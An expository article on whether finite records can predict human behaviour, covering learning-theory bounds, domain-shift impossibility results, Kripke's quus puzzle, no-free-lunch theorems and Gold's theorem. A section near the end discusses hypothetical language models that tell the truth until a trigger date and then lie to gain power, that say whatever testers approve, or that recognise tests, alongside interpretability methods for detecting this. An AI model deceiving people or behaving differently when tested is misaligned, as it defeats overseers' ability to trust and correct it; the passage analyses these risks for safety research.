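# Predicting unbounded human behaviour from finite samples

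## What a finite sample can and cannot guarantee

Researchers in economics, psychology, linguistics and machine learning try to predict what people will do from records of what people have done, such as purchases, answers in experiments, and the hours of human driving used to develop self-driving cars. Every such record is finite, but the situations people may meet are unlimited. Can a finite record settle what people would do, say or want in situations it does not contain? David Hume asked a general version of this question centuries ago. Learning theory, the mathematics of prediction from data, can answer parts of it exactly.

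Suppose a commuter's phone logs the temperature, the rain, whether she left late, and whether she cycled or took the bus on about 250 working mornings in a year without snow. The rule that she cycles unless it rains matches every entry, and so does the rule that she cycles unless something is falling from the sky. On the first snowy morning, the first rule predicts that she will cycle and the second predicts that she will take the bus. Nothing in the log favours one rule over the other.

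A *situation* is the input a person faces, such as the weather or the hour, and a *behaviour* is what the person does in response. A *dataset* is a finite list of situations paired with behaviours. The *distribution* is the set of probabilities with which situations, and behaviours in them, occur. Its *support* is the set of situations it can produce; snow, for example, was outside the support of the commuter's year. A learner, human or machine, picks a prediction rule from a set of candidates called the *hypothesis class*.

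### Training error and true error

The training error of a rule is the fraction of recorded cases that the rule gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, if that case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *A framework for supervised learning*, call these the empirical risk and the risk. An analyst can compute the training error but cares about the true error, and so needs to know how far apart the two can be.

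For a single rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data, the answer is simple. Each recorded case works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. The training error is the average of n such tosses, and averages of independent tosses settle near their mean. Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on this. For any gap ε,

P(|training error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

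Suppose a transport agency draws 10,000 mornings at random from all the commuters of a city, and a rule mispredicts 12% of them. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the right-hand side is about 0.0007. So the true error lies between 10% and 14%, unless the sample is of a kind that turns up less than once in a thousand draws. The formula assumes nothing about commuters and holds for any distribution. Small samples have much wider margins. *Some Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives a margin at 95% confidence of 0.39 for ten cases, 0.12 for a hundred and 0.04 for a thousand.

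According to the same notes, the bound does not apply to a rule chosen by looking at the data. Learning consists of choosing rules this way, and among many candidates, one may fit the record by luck. The standard fix adds up the chances of being misled by each candidate, so with m rules in the class the bound becomes 2m·e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 cases and a two-point gap, it becomes useless at around 1,500 rules. A slightly wider gap allows many more rules, because the gap depends on m only through its logarithm. At 95% confidence, 10,000 cases pin down the true error of one fixed rule to within 1.4 points, and that of every rule in a class of a million to within 3 points.

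Most useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so counting the rules doesn't work. For example, "She cycles if the temperature is above t" is a different rule for every t. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the count with a measure now called the VC dimension, in a bound that slides from Georgia Tech date to 1971. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class has a matching rule for every possible pattern of behaviour. The temperature rules can match either behaviour on a single morning, but they cannot produce cycling on the colder of two mornings and the bus on the warmer, so their VC dimension is 1. For rules that compare a weighted sum of n features with a threshold, it is n + 1. The bound is looser for classes with a higher VC dimension, and the data needed for a given accuracy grow roughly in proportion to it. If the VC dimension is infinite,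 no sample size is enough.

A finite class can also require too many examples to be learnable in practice. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) mentions the class of all predictors that fit in a C++ program of at most a billion bits. By the book's formula, learning from that class to within 2% error would take about 35 billion examples, even if one of the programs predicts perfectly.

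All of these results assume, as stated in the textbook, that every recorded case is an independent draw from one distribution and that future cases come from the same distribution. For human behaviour, it is unclear what this distribution would be, and Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that it does not exist. They imagine a dataset of millions of borrowers in which only three share a certain favourable profile, and two of those three defaulted. A "true" default probability of two thirds for that profile would change sharply with the next such borrower, and a sensible lender would not want to learn it.

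Their alternative is a finite population. They put all the cases of interest, past and future, on one list and draw some without replacement. For a class with finite VC dimension and a large enough draw, almost every possible draw has a training error close to the error on the remaining cases. The theorem therefore doesn't need a true distribution, but applying its guarantee to a particular sample still depends on drawing that sample at random. A guarantee about the commuter's next ten years would need 250 mornings picked at random from all eleven years, whereas her phone has the first 250 in a row.

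### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose that one morning in 100,000 involves a flood that closes the main bridge. The chance that 10,000 random mornings include no flood is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. It would take about 300,000 mornings to have a 95% chance of recording even one. A rule that mispredicts every flood morning adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to its true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a finite sample may always miss some fine details of the distribution, and that the accuracy parameter in their definition of learning allows for the resulting errors. But if the river changes course and the bridge floods one morning in five, the rule's error rises by as much as twenty percentage points. The Hoeffding bound is still correct, because it applied only to the old distribution of mornings.

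Situations that are individually rare can also be common in total. If there are 10,000 types of odd morning, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, together they make up a tenth of all mornings. Yet a sample of 10,000 mornings will contain only about 950 of these types. The bound still limits the average error across all the odd mornings, but it gives no information about any particular one of the 9,000 or so missing types.

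More data can protect against a situation as long as it was possible under the old distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, calculate how much data is needed using a quantity called the weight ratio. This is the smallest value of an event's old probability divided by its new one, among all events with non-negligible probability under the new distribution. The sample size required by their theorem grows in proportion to one over this ratio. For the floods, the quotient is 1/100,000 divided by 1/5, or 1/20,000, so the theorem requires at least 20,000 times as much data. For snow, in a log from a snowless year, the ratio is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

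How well past data predict future behaviour depends on how the future differs from the record. Under *covariate shift*, the frequency of situations changes, but people behave as before in each of them. For example, the next year is rainier, but the commuter still takes the bus when it rains. An analyst can often correct for this by giving the rainy days in the log more weight. Under *concept shift*, people behave differently in the same situation, as when the commuter buys a good raincoat and starts cycling in the rain. Old data are then misleading, however many there are. A later section on economic forecasts covers this kind of change. With *missing support*, the new situations, such as snow, never occurred under the old distribution. Formally, this is an extreme covariate shift in which a situation's frequency rises from zero, but reweighting cannot help because the log has no snowy days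 to weight.

Which of these cases applies depends on what the log records. If the phone had recorded "owns a raincoat" as part of the situation, the same change would count as missing support. And where a situation never occurred before, there is no old behaviour to compare with the new. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) replaces the older theory's ill-defined notion of concept shift with one based on optimal transport, a way of matching one distribution to another with the least total movement. The paper uses this definition to derive a single error bound that covers both kinds of shift, and it gives estimators for each. However, estimating a change in behaviour requires observing some of the new behaviour.

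### A bound for when the situations change

The best-known result for the case where nobody has observed it yet comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter that has learned from the email of existing users and now has to serve a new one. The *source* is the distribution behind the old, labelled data, where "labelled" means that the record includes the behaviour as well as the situation. The *target* is the distribution of the new cases, for which the learner has only situations. For every rule h in the class, up to a small correction for sample size,

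target error of h ≤ source error of h + distance + λ

The source error is the ordinary true error on the old distribution, and the results above control it.

The distance compares source and target situations only by where rules in the hypothesis class disagree. Any two rules disagree on some set of situations, which may have different probabilities under the source and the target. The distance is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. One can estimate it from unlabelled data alone by training a classifier to tell source situations from target ones. If even the best classifier can hardly separate them, the distance is small.

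The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class can achieve. λ is small if users mostly agree on what spam is, because some rule then works for both the old users and the new one, but it is large if the new user wants to keep the newsletters that everyone else throws away, because every rule then works badly for either the old users or the new one.

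The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. First, whenever h is wrong on a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the rules disagree on the target. Second, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most the distance. Third, the rules can disagree on a source case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Since λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*, the target error of h is at most its source error plus the distance plus λ. For example, if the source error is 5%, the distance is 8 percentage points and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 17%.

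The bound guarantees nothing about the commuter. The two rules about rain and falling things disagree exactly on snowy mornings, so if all the new mornings are snowy, the distance takes its maximum value of 1. An analyst can at least anticipate this from the weather forecast. λ is harder to assess. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that in general nobody can estimate it without labels from the target, which the learner lacks. The bound therefore replaces the original question with an assumption that one rule the learner could choose describes people well both before and after the shift.

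### Why some assumption is unavoidable

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no method can do without small λ or small distance. The core of their argument involves two imagined worlds. People behave identically in both worlds in every situation that the record could contain, and in opposite ways in every other situation. A learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same rule. In each situation outside the old support, that rule is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on these situations therefore add up to 100% across the two worlds, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Extra data from the old support do not help, and neither do unlabelled data from the new one. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, since within each world a given situation always leads to the same behaviour.

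Prediction can fail even when the new situations are ordinary. In one of the paper's examples, the situations lie along a line. The record contains only the odd-numbered points, all with behaviour 0, and the new cases fall on the even-numbered points, all with behaviour 1. The distance between the two distributions, as measured by simple threshold rules, is tiny. One threshold rule predicts the old cases perfectly, and another does the same for the new ones. Yet a learner who trusts the record will be wrong almost every time. No real commuter cycles at even temperatures and takes the bus at odd ones, but we can't rule this out from a log that holds only odd temperatures without also assuming something about commuters.

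The theorems show that a small distance and a small λ together guarantee success, and that the covariate shift assumption then adds nothing. Covariate shift with only one of the two does not guarantee success. Reweighting can also fail. The paper describes two tasks with the same labelled record and the same new situations, where reweighting cuts the target error from 1 to almost 0 in one task and raises it from 0 to almost 1 in the other.

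The authors' examples do not require any situation to be strictly impossible. They point out that every missing point can be given some very small probability without changing what happens, so a situation that is possible but practically never recorded is as good as absent. The theorems do describe worst cases, and the authors observe that animals, humans and machines adapt to new domains all the time. The theorems imply only that such successes rest on some relation between old and new cases, and that the labelled record cannot prove the relation holds. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions and describes the research as a search for assumptions that are both roughly true in practice and strong enough to be useful. People seem to have many such assumptions. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning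 Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, attribute the human ability to learn from few examples to common-sense expectations about physics and behaviour. For statistical learners without prior knowledge, they cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which is related to the two-worlds argument in the next section.

### Which assumptions are enough

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly specified particular assumptions and what can be guaranteed under each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the field's purpose as making the assumptions explicit, not promising extrapolation for every distribution.

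Aaronson and colleagues object to the distance term in the 2010 bound. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo but yellow in every new one. The distance between the old and new photos can then be as large as possible, although nobody would expect the network to fail. Still, no classical theorem rules out a network that labels photos correctly when the pixel is red and swaps the labels when it is yellow. Aaronson and colleagues propose restricting the learner to *sparse* rules, which use only a few of the available features. If the true rule is also sparse, a rule that fits enough training data will keep working under any new distribution that matches the old one on the features that either rule uses, however much the other features change. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features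 to search through.

An example with US census data illustrates this. Models were trained on 81,451 Californians to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested on 58,797 Texans. A model using about 100 of the 711 available data columns reached 87.5% accuracy on Californians it had not seen and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, accuracy on new Californians was still 87.6%, but on Texans it fell to 77.3%. An analyst with only Californian data would have noticed no difference between the two models. This is a single shift between two states, and the paper reports only an association. The theorem also has a condition that is hard to check for human behaviour, because it refers to the features that the true rule uses, and nobody has a list of what really drives people's behaviour.

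Other results concern new combinations of familiar things. Suppose the commuter has met rain and has been late, but never both on one morning. *SEDGE* (2026), on generating data for unseen combinations, requires that every single value already appear in training. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) proves that for a certain class of models, data that cover the range of each factor separately can determine how the factors act jointly, provided that random noise enters different interactions in different ways. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) clearly states the general idea behind both results. Two models may agree on all observed conditions and disagree elsewhere, but if the data identify the hidden structure through which conditions produce outcomes, there is reason to trust that structure under new conditions. These results may apply to a rainy morning when the commuter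 is late, but not to snow, which the sample does not include.

One can also assume something about the shape of the rule. *ANGLE* (2026) relies on a theorem about analytic functions, a very smooth kind: two of them that agree exactly on the training support must agree on the whole connected region around it. A finite sample, however, can only show approximate agreement. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. Both are analytic, and they differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at x = 10 the sine is about −0.5 and the polynomial about 1,448. The paper proposes describing the inputs differently. Someone who knows that the process repeats can record each point's position in the cycle, so that every future point falls within the range already seen. The commuter's log ends at day 365, but day 400 falls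 on a day of the week that the log already covers about fifty times. The analyst again has to assume that her life runs by the week.

A sample can be useful even if its distribution differs from that of the cases it is used to predict. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that an efficient learner can learn some classes of yes-or-no rules from one distribution but not from the distribution it will be tested on. A researcher who can choose which situations to put people in may therefore learn more about their behaviour than one who waits for situations to occur.

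A learner may also decline to answer. Stavropoulos works on methods that take the old labelled data and the new unlabelled situations, then either return a rule with a guarantee or reject the task. His version sharpens the 2010 bound by removing the training error, which leaves only the distance and λ. The two-worlds argument shows why λ cannot be removed as well. These methods must also accept the task whenever the new situations have the same distribution as the old ones. Such a learner could detect the snow in the forecast and reject the task. But if the weather stays the same and the commuter buys her raincoat, the learner has to accept, and its error stays hidden in λ until someone observes her riding in the rain.

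## Why a finite list of sums does not fix a rule

Someone who can add follows a single exact rule, so arithmetic ought to be an easy place to predict behaviour. The philosopher Saul Kripke used it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) to show how little a record settles. Suppose a pupil has only ever added numbers below 57. She may even have worked all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56 and got every one right. Now a teacher asks her for 68 + 57. The obvious prediction is 125, but her record also fits a rule that Kripke calls *quus*:

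x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

If she follows quus, she will answer 5. The choice of 57 is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that people are finite and there are infinitely many numbers, so everyone has some limit beyond which they have never added. This is called *underdetermination*: several rules fit all the data but disagree about unseen cases. Grammars learned from sentences and preferences inferred from choices raise the same problem, and later sections cover both.

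### What the observer cannot know, and what Kripke denies

Hume asked why anyone should expect a past pattern to continue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, present his argument as a dilemma. We cannot show by logic alone that the pattern will continue, because it could break without contradiction. We cannot show it from experience either, since arguing that patterns will continue because they always have assumes the principle in question.

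In 1954 Nelson Goodman added a difficulty that remains even if Hume's is solved. An object is *grue* if it is green before some time t and blue thereafter. All the evidence from before t that emeralds are green fits equally well with their being grue. Someone who expects more of the same will therefore predict green emeralds after t if they think in terms of green, and blue ones if they think in terms of grue. Quus works the same way, except that the change comes at a certain size of number instead of a certain time.

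An observer who has only the pupil's record therefore cannot know which rule she will follow next. Kripke makes a stronger claim. His imaginary sceptic grants perfect memory and full access to everything the pupil has ever done or thought, and asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant addition by "plus" rather than quus. Kripke considers about ten candidates and rejects them all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic's worry is not about knowledge, because if no such fact exists there is nothing to know or remember. Some philosophers, including Hannah Ginsborg, disagree and read the challenge as one about knowledge.

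The sceptic can accept that the pupil will say "125", but denies that anything about her makes 125 the *correct* answer, given what she meant before. Someone who only wants to predict her next answer can ignore this dispute, but it is harder to ignore for anyone who wants to know which of her answers are mistakes, or what she would want in a case she has never considered.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

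David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published a mathematical form of the observer's problem in the 1990s. If a person says yes or no in each of ten situations and the record covers six of them, the other four can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, all of which fit the record.

Averaged over the 16 completions, any predictor gets half of the unseen cases right. One that always says yes gets all four right under one completion, three under four of them, two under six, one under four, and none under the last, which makes 32 correct answers out of 64. A predictor that extends a pattern found in the six known cases also scores half, as does one that predicts the opposite of that pattern. This follows from the two-worlds argument of the previous section, because the 16 completions form eight pairs in which one member reverses every unseen answer of the other.

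The average depends on giving all 16 completions equal weight, which is a strong assumption. With equal weights, the chance of a yes in the seventh case is 50% even if all six known answers are yes, because half of the completions have a no there. The chance of another yes would still be 50% after a million recorded yeses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert had replied to such criticism that the burden of proof lies with anyone who prefers other weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he needs to justify his own, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the universe to assign probabilities to learning problems.

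A weaker result, which doesn't require weights, is that every method of predicting from data does badly in some situation where another method does well. In the example, one completion contradicts the predictor on all four unseen cases, and a rival that happens to guess that completion predicts all four correctly. Every method must therefore have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

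Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this but deny that it makes all methods equally good. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that the user supplies, and the bias comes from the class. One such method picks the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the data. With enough data, its choice comes close to the best rule in the class, so for a given class it is clearly better than a method that picks the rule with the *most* errors, whose choice comes close to the worst.

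This justification has limits, which the two authors acknowledge. It relies on the same-distribution assumption, which fails if the pupil moves on to bigger numbers. If the class contains both addition and quus, the two rules tie with no errors, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either. The justification also doesn't explain why anyone should trust the class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), a follow-up on the same argument, argues that methods can be justified relative to a class but finds no absolute justification for any class.

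Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up an argument by the philosopher Elliott Sober that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but different inferences can need different ones. Hume had supposed that they all rest on one principle, that nature is uniform. To predict that the pupil will say 125, an observer need only assume that her school teaches addition, and can check this by visiting the school. The check relies on further assumptions, for instance that teachers will go on teaching as they do now, so the regress doesn't end, but there is other evidence about those assumptions.

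### Dispositions and natural properties

A common-sense answer to Kripke is that the pupil has a disposition to add, much as a glass has a disposition to break even if nobody drops it. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. A rule that matches addition for every pair of numbers she could handle, and gives 5 for every other pair, fits her dispositions as well as addition does.

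Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. The pupil would likewise give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could keep repeating the steps she uses now. Paul Boghossian thinks the comparison fails because the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas the pupil might need a brain the size of the universe, and we could learn little about her from what she would do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with that brain.

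Mistakes cause a second problem. A pupil who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, then 28 is correct by her own rule. Jared Warren proposes counting only the stable dispositions that people show when they are clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person might still mean some quus-like function and give the sum in error. Ruling that out seems to require assuming that she means addition.

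Neither objection threatens forecasting much. Nobody needs to predict sums too long to finish in a lifetime, and a forecaster wants to predict 28 for the pupil who forgets to carry. The difficulty is finding out what the pupil's disposition is. It helps to record how she works as well as what she answers. If she adds column by column, then 68 + 57 takes only steps she has done many times: 8 + 7 is 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 6 + 5 + 1 is 12. Kripke would reply that any description of her procedure also has deviant readings, so that she might "carry" only while the numbers stay below 57. That is logically sound, but the deviant reading now requires an exception in steps that would otherwise be the same every time.

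David Lewis thought this kind of exception was the key. In 1983 he argued that the pupil means addition because adding is a way of going on as before, while quus requires doing different things in different cases, and nothing in her amounts to an intention to do that. He held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural candidates. Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Goodman had raised an older worry. If *bleen* means blue before t and green thereafter, someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue before t and bleen thereafter", so for that person green is the property with the exception in it. Lewis's answer is that green is objectively more natural. That may be true, but an observer still has to work out which vocabulary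 picks out the more natural properties.

### Preferring the simpler rule

A preference for simple rules can be made exact by measuring each rule's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it in some fixed programming language. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each hypothesis a prior probability that halves with every extra bit of program. Suppose addition takes 100 bits and quus takes 120, because its program must also specify the threshold and the answer 5. Addition then starts out 2^20, or about a million, times more probable. Both rules predict every recorded sum equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves that ratio unchanged after ten sums and after all 3,249. The record eliminates rules that don't fit it, and the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of the rest.

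Kripke rejects simplicity as an answer to his own question, because people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest account of their past answers. His objection doesn't apply to an observer, who has to choose between hypotheses. The choice of programming language is a more serious problem, because quus would be the shorter program in a language that has it built in. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for a rule differ by at most a constant, which matters less as evidence against wrong hypotheses accumulates. But more sums of numbers below 57 will never provide evidence against quus, so the constant can determine which rule the observer prefers.

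With little data, a preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong rule. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained on two sentences. In one, the English word "dog" translates to the German "Hund", and in the other, the English token "cat" translates to the French "chat". The change from "Hund" to "chat" could be due to "dog" becoming "cat", "German" becoming "French", or "word" becoming "token". A rule that uses only one of these differences fits both sentences but is wrong, because a translation depends on both the English word and the target language. According to the paper, simplicity is still a good way to resolve such cases, because needlessly complex rules often generalise poorly.

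Whether simplicity is a *good* bias depends on what the world is like. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are nothing like the equally weighted completions of the no-free-lunch theorem. Fewer than one in 500,000 of all possible strings of a given length can be compressed by even 20 bits, yet real datasets compress very well. The authors then tested whether neural networks share this leaning towards simple patterns:

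- They turned tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks still predicted well, and a bound based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to explaining their accuracy.
- They gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences generated by short formulas. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than much smaller ones did.
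- They generated ten-digit strings of zeros and ones with copies of GPT-2 that had received no training at all. Even these produced simple, repetitive strings far more often than chance would.

This is good evidence that equal weighting describes the world badly. It is circular as an answer to Hume, because it assumes that future datasets will be as compressible as past ones. It also has less bearing on the pupil than it may seem, because Goldblum and colleagues' argument is about learning problems on which a learner generalises poorly, which they distinguish from new cases outside its training distribution. For 10,000 random sums at 95% confidence, their bound on the true error of a rule with no errors on the record is 6.0% if the rule is 100 bits long and 6.6% if it is 120 bits long. So quus gets almost the same guarantee as addition, and neither guarantee extends to bigger numbers.

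Networks may also be biased toward a kind of simplicity that differs from program length. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. According to Goldblum and colleagues, this prevents them from running many short programs that would generalise well, and on problems with repeated steps they tend to learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who was studying this bias at the time, wrote that she would be "shocked" if it had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

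### What a language model has learned

In January 2025 the philosopher Marcus Arvan applied these puzzles to AI safety in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He writes that a language model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every test before that date fits both rules. The date has now passed, but the argument works with any later one. Arvan concludes that no amount of testing can show that a model is safe, and that misaligned rules are always far more probable than aligned ones because infinitely more of them fit the data.

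The first half of this is correct if "show" means "prove". The second half again wrongly gives every rule equal weight, but a large number of rules need not have a large total probability. If the first deceptive variant has a millionth of the plain rule's weight, the second has half of that, the third a quarter, and so on, then infinitely many variants together have two millionths of the plain rule's weight. The argument also undermines Arvan's own recommendation of controlling AI as societies control people, through policing, incentives and deterrence. The evidence that deterrence works is finite too, and it fits the rule "obey the law until next January" just as well.

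However, a preference for simplicity does not make a model safe. A model that learned from human approval may have learned to tell the truth or to say whatever its testers approve of. The second rule does not depend on a date and could well be as simple as the first. It is more worrying than Arvan's rule but also easier to test for, because the truthful answer differs from the approved one on questions where the researchers know the testers are mistaken.

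Researchers can also look inside a model. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that methods such as activation patching, which alters a network's internal signals to see how its output changes, can give causal evidence of deceptive reasoning that behavioural tests may miss. A model that switches rules on a certain date must have some way to track the date, and researchers can run a copy of it with a false date. Arvan replies that such evidence comes from a tiny fraction of possible situations, that simulated power is not real power, and that models may recognise a test. The 2025 paper concedes that the methods are hard to scale and that a network's internal concepts may not match human ones. Inspection therefore narrows the range of plausible rules but does not reduce it to one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) draws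 a more modest conclusion than Arvan's from the same puzzle. It argues that past use can explain why a model uses a word correctly in contexts close to its training data, but cannot by itself justify expecting the word to keep its meaning in contexts arbitrarily far from that data.

### Comparing biases

None of these replies removes the need for an inductive bias, but some biases have a much better record than others. An observer can hide the 1,568 of the pupil's sums that contain a number above 40 and test how well different learners predict them from the rest. A learner that prefers the shortest rule gets all of them right, while one that expects the answer to become 5 just beyond the largest number it has seen gets all of them wrong. The second learner would also have failed at any lower cut-off.

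A learner biased towards quus with a threshold of exactly 57 would pass every one of these tests. Evidence against it would have to come from something other than the sums the pupil has already done, such as what her school teaches or her answer to 68 + 57.

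## Learning a language from the sentences heard

A child learning English has the same problem as the pupil learning to add, but with many more rules to choose from. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, cites an estimate that children acquire their language after hearing about 4.3 million sentences. They can then produce and judge endlessly many sentences they have never heard.

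In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not learn a language from the sentences they hear without some inborn knowledge of what human languages are like. His standard example is the yes/no question. "The boy will leave" becomes "Will the boy leave?", so a child might conclude that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. The two rules give the same result for short sentences. But for "The man who did call will leave", the main-clause rule gives "Will the man who did call leave?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Did the man who call will leave?", which English speakers reject.

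In linguistics, the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus* is that children must have biases specific to language. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) break it into steps in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. A child has to find the right rule among many candidates. The speech she hears is finite and sometimes misleading, and it doesn't rule out most of the wrong rules. Children reliably find the right one anyway, and it isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do so.

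The evidence for the second step is that children rarely hear examples that show which rule is right. According to a 2002 count, sentences that distinguish the two question rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children, yet children over about four and a half consistently use the main-clause rule. For some constructions, children hear no such examples. English speakers shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?" Nobody explains this to children, yet by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do.

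The no-free-lunch results already imply that a child needs some inductive bias. Chomsky goes further, concluding that this bias is innate and specific to language. His empiricist critics reply that speech contains a lot of indirect evidence, and that general learning abilities are enough to exploit it.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a mathematical model of the child's task that became central to this dispute. In this model, a language is a set of strings, which are finite sequences of symbols. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives strings from the target one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string in the target eventually appears. After each string, it guesses a language. It *identifies* the target *in the limit* if, after some finite number of strings, its guess is right and never changes.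 The learner gets no feedback on its guesses and no examples of strings outside the target.

Some very simple lists defeat every learner in this model. Let L₁ contain only the string a, let L₂ contain a and aa, and in general let Lₙ contain the strings of one to n a's. Add one infinite language, L∞, with all strings of a's. Suppose some learner can identify every language on this list, and present strings to it as follows:

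1. Repeat a until the learner guesses L₁. It must do so at some point, since an endless run of a's is a complete presentation of L₁.
2. Add aa, and alternate a and aa until the learner guesses L₂. Again it must, or it would fail on L₂.
3. Add aaa, wait for L₃, and continue in this way forever.

The whole sequence contains every string of a's, so it is a proper presentation of L∞. But the learner has guessed L₁, then L₂, then L₃ and so on without settling on L∞, which contradicts the assumption that it can identify every language on the list.

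A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits succeeds on every Lₙ but fails on L∞. One that guesses L∞ from the start fails on L₃, because no string it hears can contradict the guess. Compromises also fail. For example, a learner that switches to L∞ after hearing a thousand different lengths gets L₁₀₀₀ wrong. The same argument works for any list that includes all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

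Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages are nested, not from their complexity or number. A learner with a single candidate can always guess that one and be right, however complex it is, and an infinite list is easy if no two languages on it share a sentence. The theorem also covers learners with biases, including those that prefer simple grammars or treat the absence of a predicted sentence as evidence against a rule.

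Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can handle a list exactly when each language L on it has a *tell-tale*, a finite set of strings from L that no smaller candidate inside L contains in full. The learner guesses the first language on the list that contains everything heard so far and whose tell-tale has appeared. It can't get stuck on a language that is too large, because the tell-tale of such a language includes a string that the target lacks. In the example, aaa is a tell-tale for L₃, since both smaller languages lack it. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings has a longest member, say with n a's, and so fits inside Lₙ.

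If children had no constraints on which languages to consider, their list would fail Angluin's condition, and they could not identify their language from examples alone. Some have concluded that children must have innate constraints. Johnson objects that this confuses two meanings of "learnable". In Gold's sense, the learner must succeed on every possible order of presentation but may take any finite time. Real children need to succeed only with normal speech, and may end up with a language that is merely close to their parents', but they must do so within a few years. Gold's model cannot include such a deadline, because if two candidate languages share some sentences, a presenter can use only those until the deadline passes. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is no obstacle to making calculators.

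### When silence is evidence

Gold's presenter need not follow the regularities of normal speech. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, assumed that a grammar also sets the probability of each sentence, and that sentences are drawn at random with those probabilities. His learner starts with prior probabilities over grammars and updates them by Bayes' rule. With probability 1 it converges on a correct grammar, even for kinds of grammar that no learner can learn in Gold's model.

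This works because the learner can now treat missing sentences as evidence. Suppose that under L∞ a string of k a's has probability 1/2ᵏ. One string in eight should then be longer than aaa. The probability that L∞ would produce a hundred strings with none longer than aaa is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, less than two in a million. If the learner keeps hearing no longer strings, L₃ soon becomes far more probable than L∞.

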